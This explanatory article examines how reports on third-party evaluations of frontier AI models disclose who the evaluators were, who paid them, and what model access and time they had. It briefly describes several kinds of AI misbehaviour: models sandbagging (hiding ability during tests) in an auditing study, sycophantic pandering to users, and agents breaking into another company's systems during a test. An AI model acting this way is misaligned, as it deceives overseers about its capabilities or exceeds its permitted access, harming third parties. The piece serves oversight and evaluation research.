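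| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies, to June 2026 | Company | Expert grades | Highest grade for risk assessment is C+; four companies get F |

An average of the figures for companies (five of thirteen, or 38%), reports (seven of twenty, or 35%) and agents with any information on third-party testing (seven of thirty, or 23%) would be meaningless. The surveys count different units, so OpenAI counts once in the transparency index, while at least three of its products count separately among the thirty agents. The surveys also measure different kinds of disclosure, and disclosing a contractor's identity is much easier than describing the access it had.

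The surveys are not fully independent, because they share contributors. Leon Staufer led both *Audit Cards* and the agent index, and Stephen Casper worked on both. Anka Reuel worked on *Audit Cards* and was a lead author of the social-impact survey. Kevin Wei contributed to the social-impact survey and the agent index, and Kevin Klyman contributed to the social-impact survey and the transparency index. People who work together are likely to have similar ideas about what a good report should contain, so they may look for the same omissions and score borderline cases the same way. This matters less for plain facts, such as whether a company names an outside tester, because anyone can check them.

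The samples are connected too. Reuel and colleagues used the transparency index to help find models, and an agent could qualify for the agent index if its developer was in the transparency index's 2024 edition. The safety index is the most separate of the five, as none of its seven experts co-wrote any of the other four surveys. But it covers many of the same companies, so part of the agreement comes from counting the same companies' habits several times.

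The focus on famous companies may also make disclosure look worse overall than it is. IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), which sell mainly to other businesses, had the three highest scores in the transparency index. IBM satisfied all five indicators on risk, including the two on outside evaluators. None of the three is among the nine companies in the safety index.

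## Do reports say who the evaluators were and who paid them?

Developers often report outside testing without identifying the testers, and hardly any reports say who paid for the work. Some of this information is available elsewhere. A few evaluators publish their own policies on money and independence, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside evaluators. These documents help explain how a developer can influence an outside test without anyone falsifying a result.

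### Names, expertise and backgrounds

If a report names the organisation that ran a test, readers can look up its earlier work, its funding and its policy on conflicts of interest. AI evaluators have no established system of accreditation, so their reputation matters a great deal, and readers can't judge it if the report doesn't name them. Several experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues said that people mostly judge evaluators informally, from impressions of their work and standing.

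Google DeepMind often mentions third-party assessment without naming the people or organisations involved, as Brundage and colleagues observe. They add that outsiders usually can't tell whether these assessors are free to discuss their work, or how rigorous it was. Sometimes the evaluator discloses the relationship instead. METR lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments. But readers can't tell from that list whether METR was one of the unnamed assessors in any particular Google DeepMind report.

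Even when a report names the evaluator, readers may not know who did the work. Evaluation organisations are small (Brundage and colleagues put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20), and most specialise. They can hire subcontractors for work outside their expertise, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead auditor could serve as a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. One remedy they suggest is to have lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

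A statement of expertise lets readers judge whether the testers were competent to do the test, which usually takes more than one kind of knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, reports on how its members use third-party assessments and says that an assessor who repeats a developer's tests needs both technical skill in AI and knowledge of the risk, such as a biologist's knowledge of pathogens. A biologist may recognise a workable laboratory protocol but not know how to get the model's best answer, and an AI engineer may have the opposite problem. If a report mentions only "biology experts", readers can't tell whether the testers also had the necessary AI skills.

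Testers' expertise matters even more when the result is their own judgement. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited a panel of specialists to try out biological scenarios they had devised themselves. They used a "helpful-only" model, which OpenAI had trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. The specialists then scored how much the model could help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

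There is no answer key for checking a panel's ratings of a model's advice. A virologist with twenty years' experience might rate the advice as trivial because they have forgotten which steps defeat a beginner, while a recent graduate might rate the same advice as very useful. An average score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the panel's specialities and experience.

Testers' cultural and demographic backgrounds are most relevant when they have to judge what is offensive or work in several languages. OpenAI gives an example of how to report them in its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Before launching GPT-4o, the company worked with more than 100 external red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. These totals suggest that the testers could have found failures that an English-speaking team would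 miss. But they don't show how many people tested the model in each language, or whether those people also knew about subjects such as computer security. Some languages may have had only one or two testers.

### The case for anonymity

There are good reasons to keep some testers' names private. Someone who has spent weeks asking an unrestricted model for help with a biological attack may know things that criminals or foreign governments would like to know. Publishing that person's name could also attract harassment. Testers may also reasonably object to their employer's customers knowing their ethnicity or political views, even if this information would help readers interpret their ratings.

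Staufer and colleagues accept the concern about privacy and suggest that reports give background information anonymously and in aggregate. OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o do this without identifying anyone. The approach works less well for small teams. If a report describes the three people who ran a test as a virologist, a chemist and a former police officer, other specialists might be able to guess all three names. A small team could use broader categories, for example by stating that everyone had a doctorate in a relevant science and that two had evaluated AI models before.

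These arguments are about protecting individuals, and they seldom justify hiding an organisation's name. METR, for example, publicises its own work with developers. A government team that tests models against classified threats might be an exception. It is hard to see what risk comes from naming a commercial or non-profit evaluator, and doing so helps other companies as well as readers. Brundage and colleagues note that companies can't seek out a good evaluator if they don't know who it was.

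### What developers engage evaluators to do

The developer normally decides whether and when to have an outside assessment. The Frontier Model Forum writes that developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This may be sensible, because testing an early, unfinished model can waste effort. But a developer could also use its control of the timing to bring evaluators in too late to find much, or too late for a bad result to delay the launch.

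The Frontier Model Forum describes three functions of third-party assessments: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders check the developer's work by repeating some of its tests, reviewing its methods, or examining whether its evidence supports its conclusions. In a robustness assessment, they use their own methods or try to break the model's safeguards. In a supplementary assessment, they provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for instance during a busy period of testing.

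These roles give evaluators very different amounts of independence. An outsider who supplements the developer's team is close to a contractor on a first-party evaluation, and the Frontier Model Forum says such work is less about assessing safety claims about the model. Yet a system card could call both a supplementary assessment and a robustness assessment "third-party testing". A report can prevent this confusion by stating who designed the tests and who drew the conclusions.

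A review of the developer's methods also has limits. The Frontier Model Forum points out that reviewers who only study a test's design can't catch mistakes made in running it. Such a review can still be worthwhile. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain it to give dangerous help with biology or hacking. Few outside organisations have the equipment for an experiment on that scale, so OpenAI ran it and asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks.

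The reviewers' comments led OpenAI to change the experiment. The company then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This is unusually helpful to readers, who can see where the reviewers and OpenAI disagreed and judge OpenAI's reasons for themselves.

The Frontier Model Forum's report is limited evidence about the industry. It covers approaches that the Forum's members have used or considered, but not how often they use each one. It is also the developers' account of their own conduct, so it contains more about what evaluators can do for developers than about how developers might pressure evaluators.

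### Payment and the hope of more work

The most obvious conflict of interest would be a fee that depended on the result. OpenAI says it never makes payment depend on an assessment's findings. SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help people cause biological harm, refuses funding on those terms. Such rules are necessary, but Brundage and colleagues argue that they aren't enough, because an evaluator might still think that future work depends on a favourable finding. An evaluator can come to think this without any threat from the developer.

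OpenAI offers compensation to all its third-party assessors. Some decline it, but the company doesn't say which ones. It counts free or subsidised use of its models as compensation, as well as money. METR uses the word differently. It says that it accepts no compensation for assessing risks, but that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free model access and tokens (the units in which developers measure and charge for a model's use). METR uses these for research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

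A developer can therefore count free tokens as compensation when the evaluator's own report does not. There is nothing sinister about providing them, since testing a model requires using it and large tests are expensive. But if a report says only that the evaluator was unpaid, the developer may have given it nothing or may have covered a large computing bill. A reader would want to know roughly how much the tokens were worth and whether the evaluator could use them on unrelated projects.

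METR is funded by donations and says on its fundraising page that it cannot accept any from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In its description of itself, METR also says its policy is to disclose in its reports any conflicts of interest it has been unable to mitigate. SecureBio asks some companies to pay for an assessment, accepts no funding for other assessments, and says in every public report which of these applied. Someone who reads only the developer's summary of the same work may not learn whether the developer paid for it.

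The UK's AI Security Institute doesn't need developers' fees. It reports annual funding of £66 million, according to Brundage and colleagues, and has more than 100 technical staff. OpenAI lists its work with the British and American institutes separately from its third-party assessments, so its offer of compensation to all assessors may not extend to the institutes.

Individual testers can also have financial interests. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note that some people qualified to assess AI models come from AI companies and usually can't sell their shares until a set period has passed. Others may hope to work for the company they are evaluating. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit. They would let other team members hold shares if they disclose them, because excluding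 everyone with shares could leave too few qualified people.

Income from clients raises similar problems. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than about 10% or 15% of its annual fees. An evaluator with five clients paying equal fees would get 20% from each. It would need seven such clients to get below 15%, and eleven to get below 10%. There are few frontier developers, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditing may need a higher threshold, or that audit firms could take on other kinds of client. Until there is an agreed limit, the most useful disclosure is the percentage of the evaluator's annual fees that comes from the client.

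Paying for a test can also give a developer access to the test itself. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems by the research organisation Epoch AI, and had access to problems in it. A developer with that access could train a model on the problems, or use them to choose between versions of a model, which would tend to favour the version that happened to suit those problems. Either could raise the score by more than the model's mathematical ability had improved. Anyone comparing OpenAI's score with a competitor's therefore needs to know about the funding and the access, whether or not OpenAI did either.

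SecureBio guards against this in several ways. It keeps some tasks entirely private and regularly compares how models do on those and on the rest, since a model that has seen the other tasks should do suspiciously well on them. When it runs tests on developers' behalf, it withholds the solutions and reports only summary statistics, so that a developer can't work out which tasks its model failed. SecureBio also forbids companies to train on any part of its tests, and the private tasks give it some check on whether they comply.

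### What evaluators are free to publish

OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, which allow the company to share confidential information with them. OpenAI also reviews and approves their publications, and says it does this to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's report on o1 both went through this kind of review before publication.

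The contract excerpts give OpenAI more power than this description implies. One clause allows evaluators to use their work for research and academic publication, provided the use is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information, and has OpenAI's written approval. The clause doesn't limit OpenAI's grounds for refusal, so the company could in principle block a paper because the findings were embarrassing. Nothing in the excerpts suggests that it has, but evaluators may keep the possibility in mind when wording criticism.

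The definition of confidential information is also broad, covering unreleased models, their outputs, and any work the evaluator produced by using them. A model counts as unreleased if the public doesn't have it on the date the evaluator wants to publish, so evaluators may have more freedom after a launch. But the definition also applies to individual versions and snapshots, and OpenAI often gives evaluators early ones. If the public never gets the snapshot that an evaluator tested, the results could remain confidential even after the finished model comes out. The same could happen if OpenAI decided not to release a model because of what the evaluators found.

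Another excerpted clause makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator bound by it would need OpenAI's permission to disclose them to readers. Similar clauses at other companies could help explain why Staufer and colleagues found almost nothing about evaluators' contracts in the twenty reports they examined. If so, the evaluators would not be solely to blame for the omission.

OpenAI calls the excerpts "illustrative", and they refer to the parties by different names, so they may come from several contracts. One of the more generous passages ends confidentiality after two years for anything that isn't a trade secret, and exempts non-commercial research on the publicly released version of a model. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the excerpts, since such terms are usually secret, but readers still can't tell which terms applied to a particular report.

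SecureBio describes a narrower kind of review, in which developers see its reports before publication and can point out confidential business information for it to remove, but have no authority to remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio has published reports on OpenAI models, including GPT-5.5. The clause in OpenAI's excerpts would have let the company block such reports altogether. SecureBio may have negotiated better terms, OpenAI may have changed its contracts since 2025, or SecureBio may trust OpenAI not to use its veto. A right to publish would give readers much more assurance than OpenAI's permission for past reports.

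Evaluators who accept no payment can face restrictions too. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and review non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company and gave the companies a right of approval over non-public evidence, according to its announcement, reposted in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Companies would be unlikely to share their secrets without a right like this. But a company could approve only the reassuring evidence, which would make the published report misleading even if every sentence in it were accurate.

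An evaluator can reduce this danger without revealing secrets. When SecureBio leaves something out of a report, it says whether the omission materially affects the conclusions. Similarly, METR has read the unredacted version of a developer's own safety document and commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. Readers have to take the evaluator's word, but the evaluator has seen the missing material and, unlike the developer, doesn't have a product to sell.

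### Dependence on access

Even evaluators that accept no money from developers need access to unreleased models, and Brundage and colleagues think this may put them under implicit pressure to avoid findings that could lead developers to deny them access in future. Neither the British institute's public funding nor the donations METR receives remove this pressure.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its Claude models might engage in sabotage, red-teamed the company's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents, and assessed how far AI was speeding up research there in October 2026. With each project, METR presumably learns more about how Anthropic works, which should make it better at spotting problems. But as the relationship grows, METR also has more to lose if Anthropic stops cooperating.

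Evaluators have some protection against pressure to soften their reports. An evaluator caught doing so would lose its reputation for good, honest work, which is the main thing it has to offer. A well-known evaluator that works with five developers can also risk annoying one of them, and that developer might find it embarrassing to explain why it ended the relationship. A new organisation with one client has neither advantage. Reports could therefore help readers by stating how often the evaluator has worked with the developer before and whether the two have already agreed on another project.

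### Evidence from financial auditing

Companies have been paying for independent scrutiny for much longer in financial auditing than in AI evaluation. Koivula and Tlaie write that empirical research on financial auditing has found a systematic bias towards conclusions that suit the company's management when auditors have incentives of this kind, but they don't say how large the bias is.

The best-known case is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. It paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. The consulting gave Andersen another large source of income to protect, and it meant that Andersen's auditors could end up examining work their own firm had helped design. Enron is famous because it went so badly wrong, so we can't use it to judge how often such conflicts distort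 audits.

The comparison with AI evaluation is imperfect. Some AI evaluators refuse payment, so money should influence them less than it influences accountants. But financial audits are often compulsory, and a company that falls out with its auditor has to find another, whereas an AI developer can usually go without outside evaluation. Accountants who resist a client also have professional standards and a regulator to support them, and AI evaluators have little of either. The evidence from accounting is therefore a good reason to expect conflicts of interest to affect some AI evaluations, but readers can't use it to work out how much to discount a particular report.

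Donations could create the opposite bias, because a donor who funds an evaluator out of concern about AI may be more impressed by an alarming report than by a dull one. Disclosing donations matters for the same reason as disclosing fees.

### Pooled funding

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. The German inspection associations known as TÜV inspired their proposal. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than twenty entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and the system later spread to vehicles and medical devices.

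In their example, each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI. They put that expenditure at $19 billion to $100 billion for leading companies, and calculate that each would pay between $10 million and $50 million. Even one company's payment would be large for the field, although $50 million is still less than the British institute's annual budget.

The main advantage of a pooled fund is that a company could no longer choose a lenient evaluator or reward one with more work. Much would depend on who controlled the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run it, with advice from industry and civil society, partly because competitors that pool their resources can face antitrust problems. But they also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum should bring together the founding members and provide the initial money. If contributions are voluntary,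 the largest companies could influence the fund by threatening to leave.

That threat would have no force under a compulsory levy or a pool run by a regulator. Brundage and colleagues list both as alternatives to direct payment, along with payment by insurers, who have a financial interest in accurate estimates of risk. They don't recommend any one model, because there is little evidence about how well the alternatives work. Many of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably benefit if more money became available. The paper lists everyone's affiliation on its first page.

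The small number of evaluators is another difficulty. Koivula and Tlaie propose that evaluators working with a single company be replaced after a set period, as the UK requires for the auditors of listed companies. But Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time at organisations dedicated to evaluating frontier AI, and these organisations tend to specialise. If the best team for testing biological risks had to be replaced, the new team might be more independent but less able to find problems.

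A fund would also leave developers in control of access to their models. Koivula and Tlaie want evaluators to have a protected way to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate, but a voluntary fund could do little to a company willing to leave. Developers would probably also keep hiring evaluators directly for the supplementary work that the Frontier Model Forum describes. An evaluator could then receive its assessment fee from the fund and a larger sum from the developer for other services, much as Arthur Andersen did with its auditing and consulting. Unless the fund restricted such work or made evaluators disclose it, a report could truthfully state that the developer had not paid for the assessment without disclosing how much the evaluator depended on that developer.

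## Do reports say what access the evaluators had?

Most reports don't. Only seven of the twenty reports in the 2025 survey disclosed anything about the evaluators' access or resources. Even the statement that "the evaluators had access to the model" may be uninformative. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) separate three things it does not specify: what the evaluators could do with the model, what the developer told them about it, and how long they had. If any of these is too limited, the evaluation can miss an ability the model has (a false negative).

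### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, evaluators can send inputs to a model and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the values the model computes internally. White-box access covers the full internals, including the weights, which are the numbers that a model learns in training. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out which tests each kind permits:

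| Access | What evaluators can use | Tests it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Benchmarks; attacks written by hand; automated attacks that need only the outputs; attacks developed on a different model |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word | All of the above, plus attacks guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | Weights, internal values and the ability to retrain the model | All of the above, plus more efficient automated attacks, changes to the model's internal state, studies of what it represents internally, and retraining |

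Probabilities are useful because a language model chooses its output partly at random. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question with probability 0.3. A black-box evaluator sees only whether each answer is right and needs many attempts to estimate that probability, whereas a grey-box evaluator can read it directly. Charnock and colleagues point out that this gives stronger statistical results from fewer attempts, which could partly make up for a short evaluation.

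Casper and colleagues illustrate white-box access with a test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. In their example, an auditor checks whether a model changes its answers to suit conservative or liberal users. A black-box auditor can compare the model's answers to many questions, but other questions might have given a different result. A white-box auditor can also check whether the model's internal values differ between the two kinds of user. If nobody could tell from those values which kind of user the model was talking to, that would be stronger evidence that it doesn't pander to their politics.

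The labels for access levels aren't standardised. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, as a white-box technique. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, and reserve the white-box label for cases where the evaluator can also define what the training rewards. If a report mentions only "grey-box access", readers can't tell whether the evaluators could fine-tune the model, which is one of the best ways to bring out abilities that a developer has tried to suppress.

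### The version and the conditions

"Black-box" covers a particularly wide range of access. In Charnock and colleagues' classification, it includes both querying the model with every safeguard running and querying a helpful-only version with the filters off while reading its reasoning. Readers therefore also need to know which version was tested, which safeguards were running, and whether the evaluators could read the model's reasoning.

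One detail of access is which checkpoint the evaluators tested, meaning which version of the model saved during training. The final checkpoint is closest to what customers will use, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only that version, shortly before release, comes too late for some risks. A company's own staff may use a model long before the public can. Apollo's example is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final checkpoint couldn't have caught it. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is working towards becoming an embedded evaluator, with access like an employee's.

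Testing early also has a drawback, because later changes to the model can make the results out of date. Evaluators can reasonably test early or late, but a report should identify the checkpoint and say whether the developer trained the model further after the test.

"Safeguards off" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to refusal training, classifiers or restrictions in the system prompt, and a report needs to cover all three. Refusal training is part of the model itself, so evaluators usually need a helpful-only version to avoid its effects. Classifiers are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and the developer can switch them off. If they are left running, they may block the answers evaluators want to measure, even when the model is helpful-only. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, which can also include restrictions.

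Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer. A failure can look the same whether the model was unable to do the task, unwilling to do it, or holding back, and evaluators have a better chance of telling which if they can read the chain of thought.

Rate limits restrict how many requests an evaluator can make in a given period. A low limit may allow too few attempts for a statistically useful result, which is one reason Charnock and colleagues object to testing through an ordinary commercial account.

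Whether evaluators could fine-tune a model matters most when its users will be able to. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. Evaluators who couldn't fine-tune such a model couldn't test one of the easiest ways for a malicious user to make it more dangerous. Fine-tuning can be worth testing even when the weights are secret, because someone might steal them.

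### Information and time

A developer can also help evaluators by giving them information about the model. Charnock and colleagues divide this information into four kinds: the training data, the configuration of the released product, the developer's own tests, and the model's safeguards. For each kind, they distinguish minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure. For training data, minimal disclosure might be a list of the topics the developer excluded, while comprehensive disclosure would include a detailed breakdown of the contents and a controlled way to search them.

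Evaluators' access to the developer's own test results ranges from a yes-or-no assurance to full reports and transcripts. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. An assurance like this is better than nothing, but an evaluator with only that can't judge whether the internal tests were any good.

Casper and colleagues call such information "outside-the-box" access and show how much the other kinds of access can depend on it. Fine-tuning a model well requires settings and code that a developer may have spent weeks or months refining. An evaluator who is allowed to fine-tune a model, but has only a week and no help from the developer, may benefit little from that access.

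Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues, who give the period as one week elsewhere in their paper. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days, or four working weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems. They can use existing tools and public benchmarks, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong.

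The number of days is an incomplete measure because it leaves out the number of people. Two people working for ten days put in the same 160 hours as ten people working for two days, but only the pair would have time for a test that takes the model three days to finish. Ideally, a report should give both the dates and the hours worked.

Charnock and colleagues judge that access has improved. In some recent evaluations, developers let outsiders read the chain of thought and gave them more time. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given the British and American institutes several versions of their safeguards to attack, along with details of known weaknesses. But Charnock and colleagues still find access inconsistent, and the information limited and often impossible to verify. Readers therefore can't safely assume that access was the same in any two evaluations, even if both involved the same developer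 and evaluator.

### The proposed access levels

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to make comparison easier. They believe these match three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code, although they admit the code is open to interpretation.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, with earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the chain of thought, and the option to switch classifiers off | AL1 plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the model selects words, word probabilities, and the classifiers' responses | AL2 plus full access to internal values and to the classifiers, and fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines |
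| Information | Topics in the training data, the system prompt, the model's tools and permissions, assertions about internal tests, and how the safeguards work | AL1 plus detailed product settings and a detailed description of the developer's test methods | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, and the safeguards' thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
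| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Models with significantly greater capabilities | Very large jumps in capability, especially when the release decision depends on the results |

By this standard, the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had too little time to meet even the lowest level, regardless of what else Anthropic gave them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can already provide AL2. In January 2026 they described AL3 as experimental, because outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a model with secret weights.

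The levels are a useful start, but they have some inconsistencies. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators at AL1 have "minimal time" and can't repeat their tests, yet they give AL1 the same 20 business days as AL2. They also describe the information at AL1 as minimal, but it includes safeguard details that their own classification ranks as substantial. And a developer could reasonably offer AL3 information with AL1 model access. A report that claimed only "AL2" could therefore be misunderstood, and it would be safer to address each row of the table.

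The AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which Brundage and colleagues proposed in the same month, are another possible source of confusion. They describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the highest level, auditors should be able to rule out serious deception by the company. The higher levels require deeper access, but access alone isn't enough to reach them.

### How access changes what a result means

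Suppose evaluators ask a model to carry out a dangerous task 50 times, and it fails every time. This doesn't show that its success rate is zero. If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

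For 50 attempts, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%. A model with that success rate would fail all 50 attempts in one in twenty tests.

If the safeguards were on and the model refused 30 times, only 20 attempts would give evidence about its ability, and the bound would rise to about 14%. The model and the headline result ("no successes in 50 attempts") would be the same, but the evaluators could rule out much less.

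The difference matters because an attacker may need only one success. To have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, an attacker would need about 50 attempts if the true rate were 5.8%, but only about 20 if it were 14%.

A report should give both numbers, because all 50 attempts count for a claim about the released product, but only the 20 count for a claim about the model's capabilities. *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a study in which language models audited small medical prediction networks, recommends counting refusals separately from wrong answers. In one part of that study, a more explicit instruction removed the refusals, so the refusals were weak evidence of what the models could do.

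Time and rate limits affect the result in the same way. If each attempt takes four hours and the developer allows two at once, evaluators working day and night can make 12 attempts a day. If none succeeds, five days (60 attempts) give a bound of about 4.9%, and 20 days (240 attempts) give about 1.2%. A bound of 1% would take 299 attempts.

The formula accounts only for bad luck in a limited number of attempts. It doesn't account for weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to bring out the model's best performance. If the evaluators used a poor prompt or left out a tool the model needed, they could run 10,000 failed attempts and calculate a bound of 0.03%. That bound would be correct for that prompt and those tools, but useless for estimating what a more skilful attacker could achieve. The same problem would arise if the model deliberately underperformed.

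The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 50 attempts were five at each of ten tasks, and the model either can or can't do a given task, the repeats would add almost no information. With ten observations instead of 50, the bound on the share of similar tasks the model could do is about 26%. Excluding refusals also assumes that the model doesn't refuse the tasks it would be best at.

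### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, which lets evaluators only query a system and see its outputs, isn't enough for a rigorous audit. A model can receive so many possible inputs that evaluators can test only a tiny fraction of them, and their choice of inputs affects the result. Finding no fault therefore doesn't prove that there is none. Evaluators also can't always tell which part of a system is responsible for its behavior. A chatbot may seem harmless because the model is harmless or because a filter catches its worst answers, and an evaluator who can't tell which won't know what would happen if the filter failed.

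They also argue that a product needs more than a black-box test even if customers can use it only as a black box. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on such products using white-box access to another model. An evaluator restricted to black-box methods might miss these attacks, because they can look like meaningless text that a person would be unlikely to try.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more favourable to black-box testing. It argues that black-box access should be the minimum for an audit and lists several advantages: the same method works on any kind of model, it involves less risk than deeper access, and it shows how the system behaves in use. This doesn't really contradict Casper and colleagues, since a minimum can be necessary without being sufficient. They also accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box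 ones, and that methods for interpreting a model's internals are still imperfect.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) later tested directly what deeper access adds. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they hid part of their ability during tests. A second team tried to identify the sandbagging models. At first it could question the models and examine their internal values but not retrain them. It judged only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly accusing all three honest ones. When it was then allowed to retrain the models, it judged two correctly, including the sandbagging model it had missed.

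Two out of five is still a poor result, but the retraining was more useful than that score suggests because it consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It also sometimes improved honest models, which made it hard to tell which models were sandbagging. This matters less to someone who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be. Without permission to retrain, an evaluator could have reported that a model lacked an ability it actually had.

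The team had 160 hours for the first stage and another 80 for the second. The first stage was equivalent to one week's work for four people, about what an outside evaluator might get. Some of the improvement could have come from the extra time, although nobody told the team its score between the stages. Taylor and colleagues don't claim statistical precision because there were so few models. The models were also deliberately made to sandbag, and sandbagging that developed without such intervention might be easier or harder to detect.

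White-box access doesn't always help. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) gave an AI investigator different tools and had it look for hidden behaviours in 56 models. With an ordinary chat interface, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool was a black-box one that used a second model to generate a wide variety of prompts, and it raised the success rate to 58%. White-box tools helped with some models but made little difference or reduced success with others.

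The investigator was a fairly small AI model, so human experts might make better use of the white-box tools. Some of the black-box tools also gave the investigator more control over the tested model's input than an ordinary chat window does. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a report's access level as a measure of its quality, since a skilled team with black-box access may find more than an inexperienced one with access to the weights.

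Casper co-wrote both the 2024 paper and the one that proposes the access levels, so the two papers' agreement isn't independent support. Three of the 2024 paper's co-authors worked for Apollo Research, which would benefit professionally from deeper access. The two experiments have the advantage that the researchers knew which models had something hidden in them, so they could count the investigators' mistakes.

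### Why developers restrict access

Developers worry about losing secrets. Someone who can see enough of a model's internal values may be able to work out parts of its design, and full white-box access could let them copy the model. Evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. A helpful-only version could also help a malicious evaluator commit the crimes the test was about. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives similar reasons for not publishing all of the company's safety information. Some of it would help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive.

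The developer can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting evaluators run their analyses through a controlled interface. Evaluators could also write their tests on a mock version of the model, and the developer would then run those tests on the real one. For the most sensitive work, evaluators could use a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts can require confidentiality, and the developer can give each person only the access they need, record what they do and close their accounts when the evaluation ends.

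Casper and colleagues think such measures could reduce the risk to nearly the level that developers already accept from their own staff. Employees may even be more likely than evaluators to pass ideas to a competitor, since AI companies often recruit from each other.

These safeguards have limits. Even if the weights stay on the developer's servers, someone might still be able to reconstruct them, because some combinations of internal values reveal a lot. Casper and colleagues say that designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is an open research problem. Newer tools for analysing data without revealing it are still too slow or awkward for reliable use on very large models. A confidentiality agreement gives the developer a remedy after a leak but can't make the leaked information secret again.

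Another objection, probably a common one, is that giving evaluators access takes staff time. Someone has to set up the interface, answer questions and supervise the evaluators, often while the company is rushing to finish the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms, which would shorten negotiations, and a single employee to coordinate the work. Both should help, although coordinating also takes that employee's time. They add that companies often volunteer for outside assessments, so the benefits may outweigh the burden. That is weak support for deeper access, because a company that finds a week of black-box testing worthwhile may not think the same of a month of white-box testing.

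Some developers have recently given evaluators more access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Other evaluators have more limited access. A report that used the phrase "employee-level access" would still have to explain it and state whether METR could retrain a model or examine its internal values.

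OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

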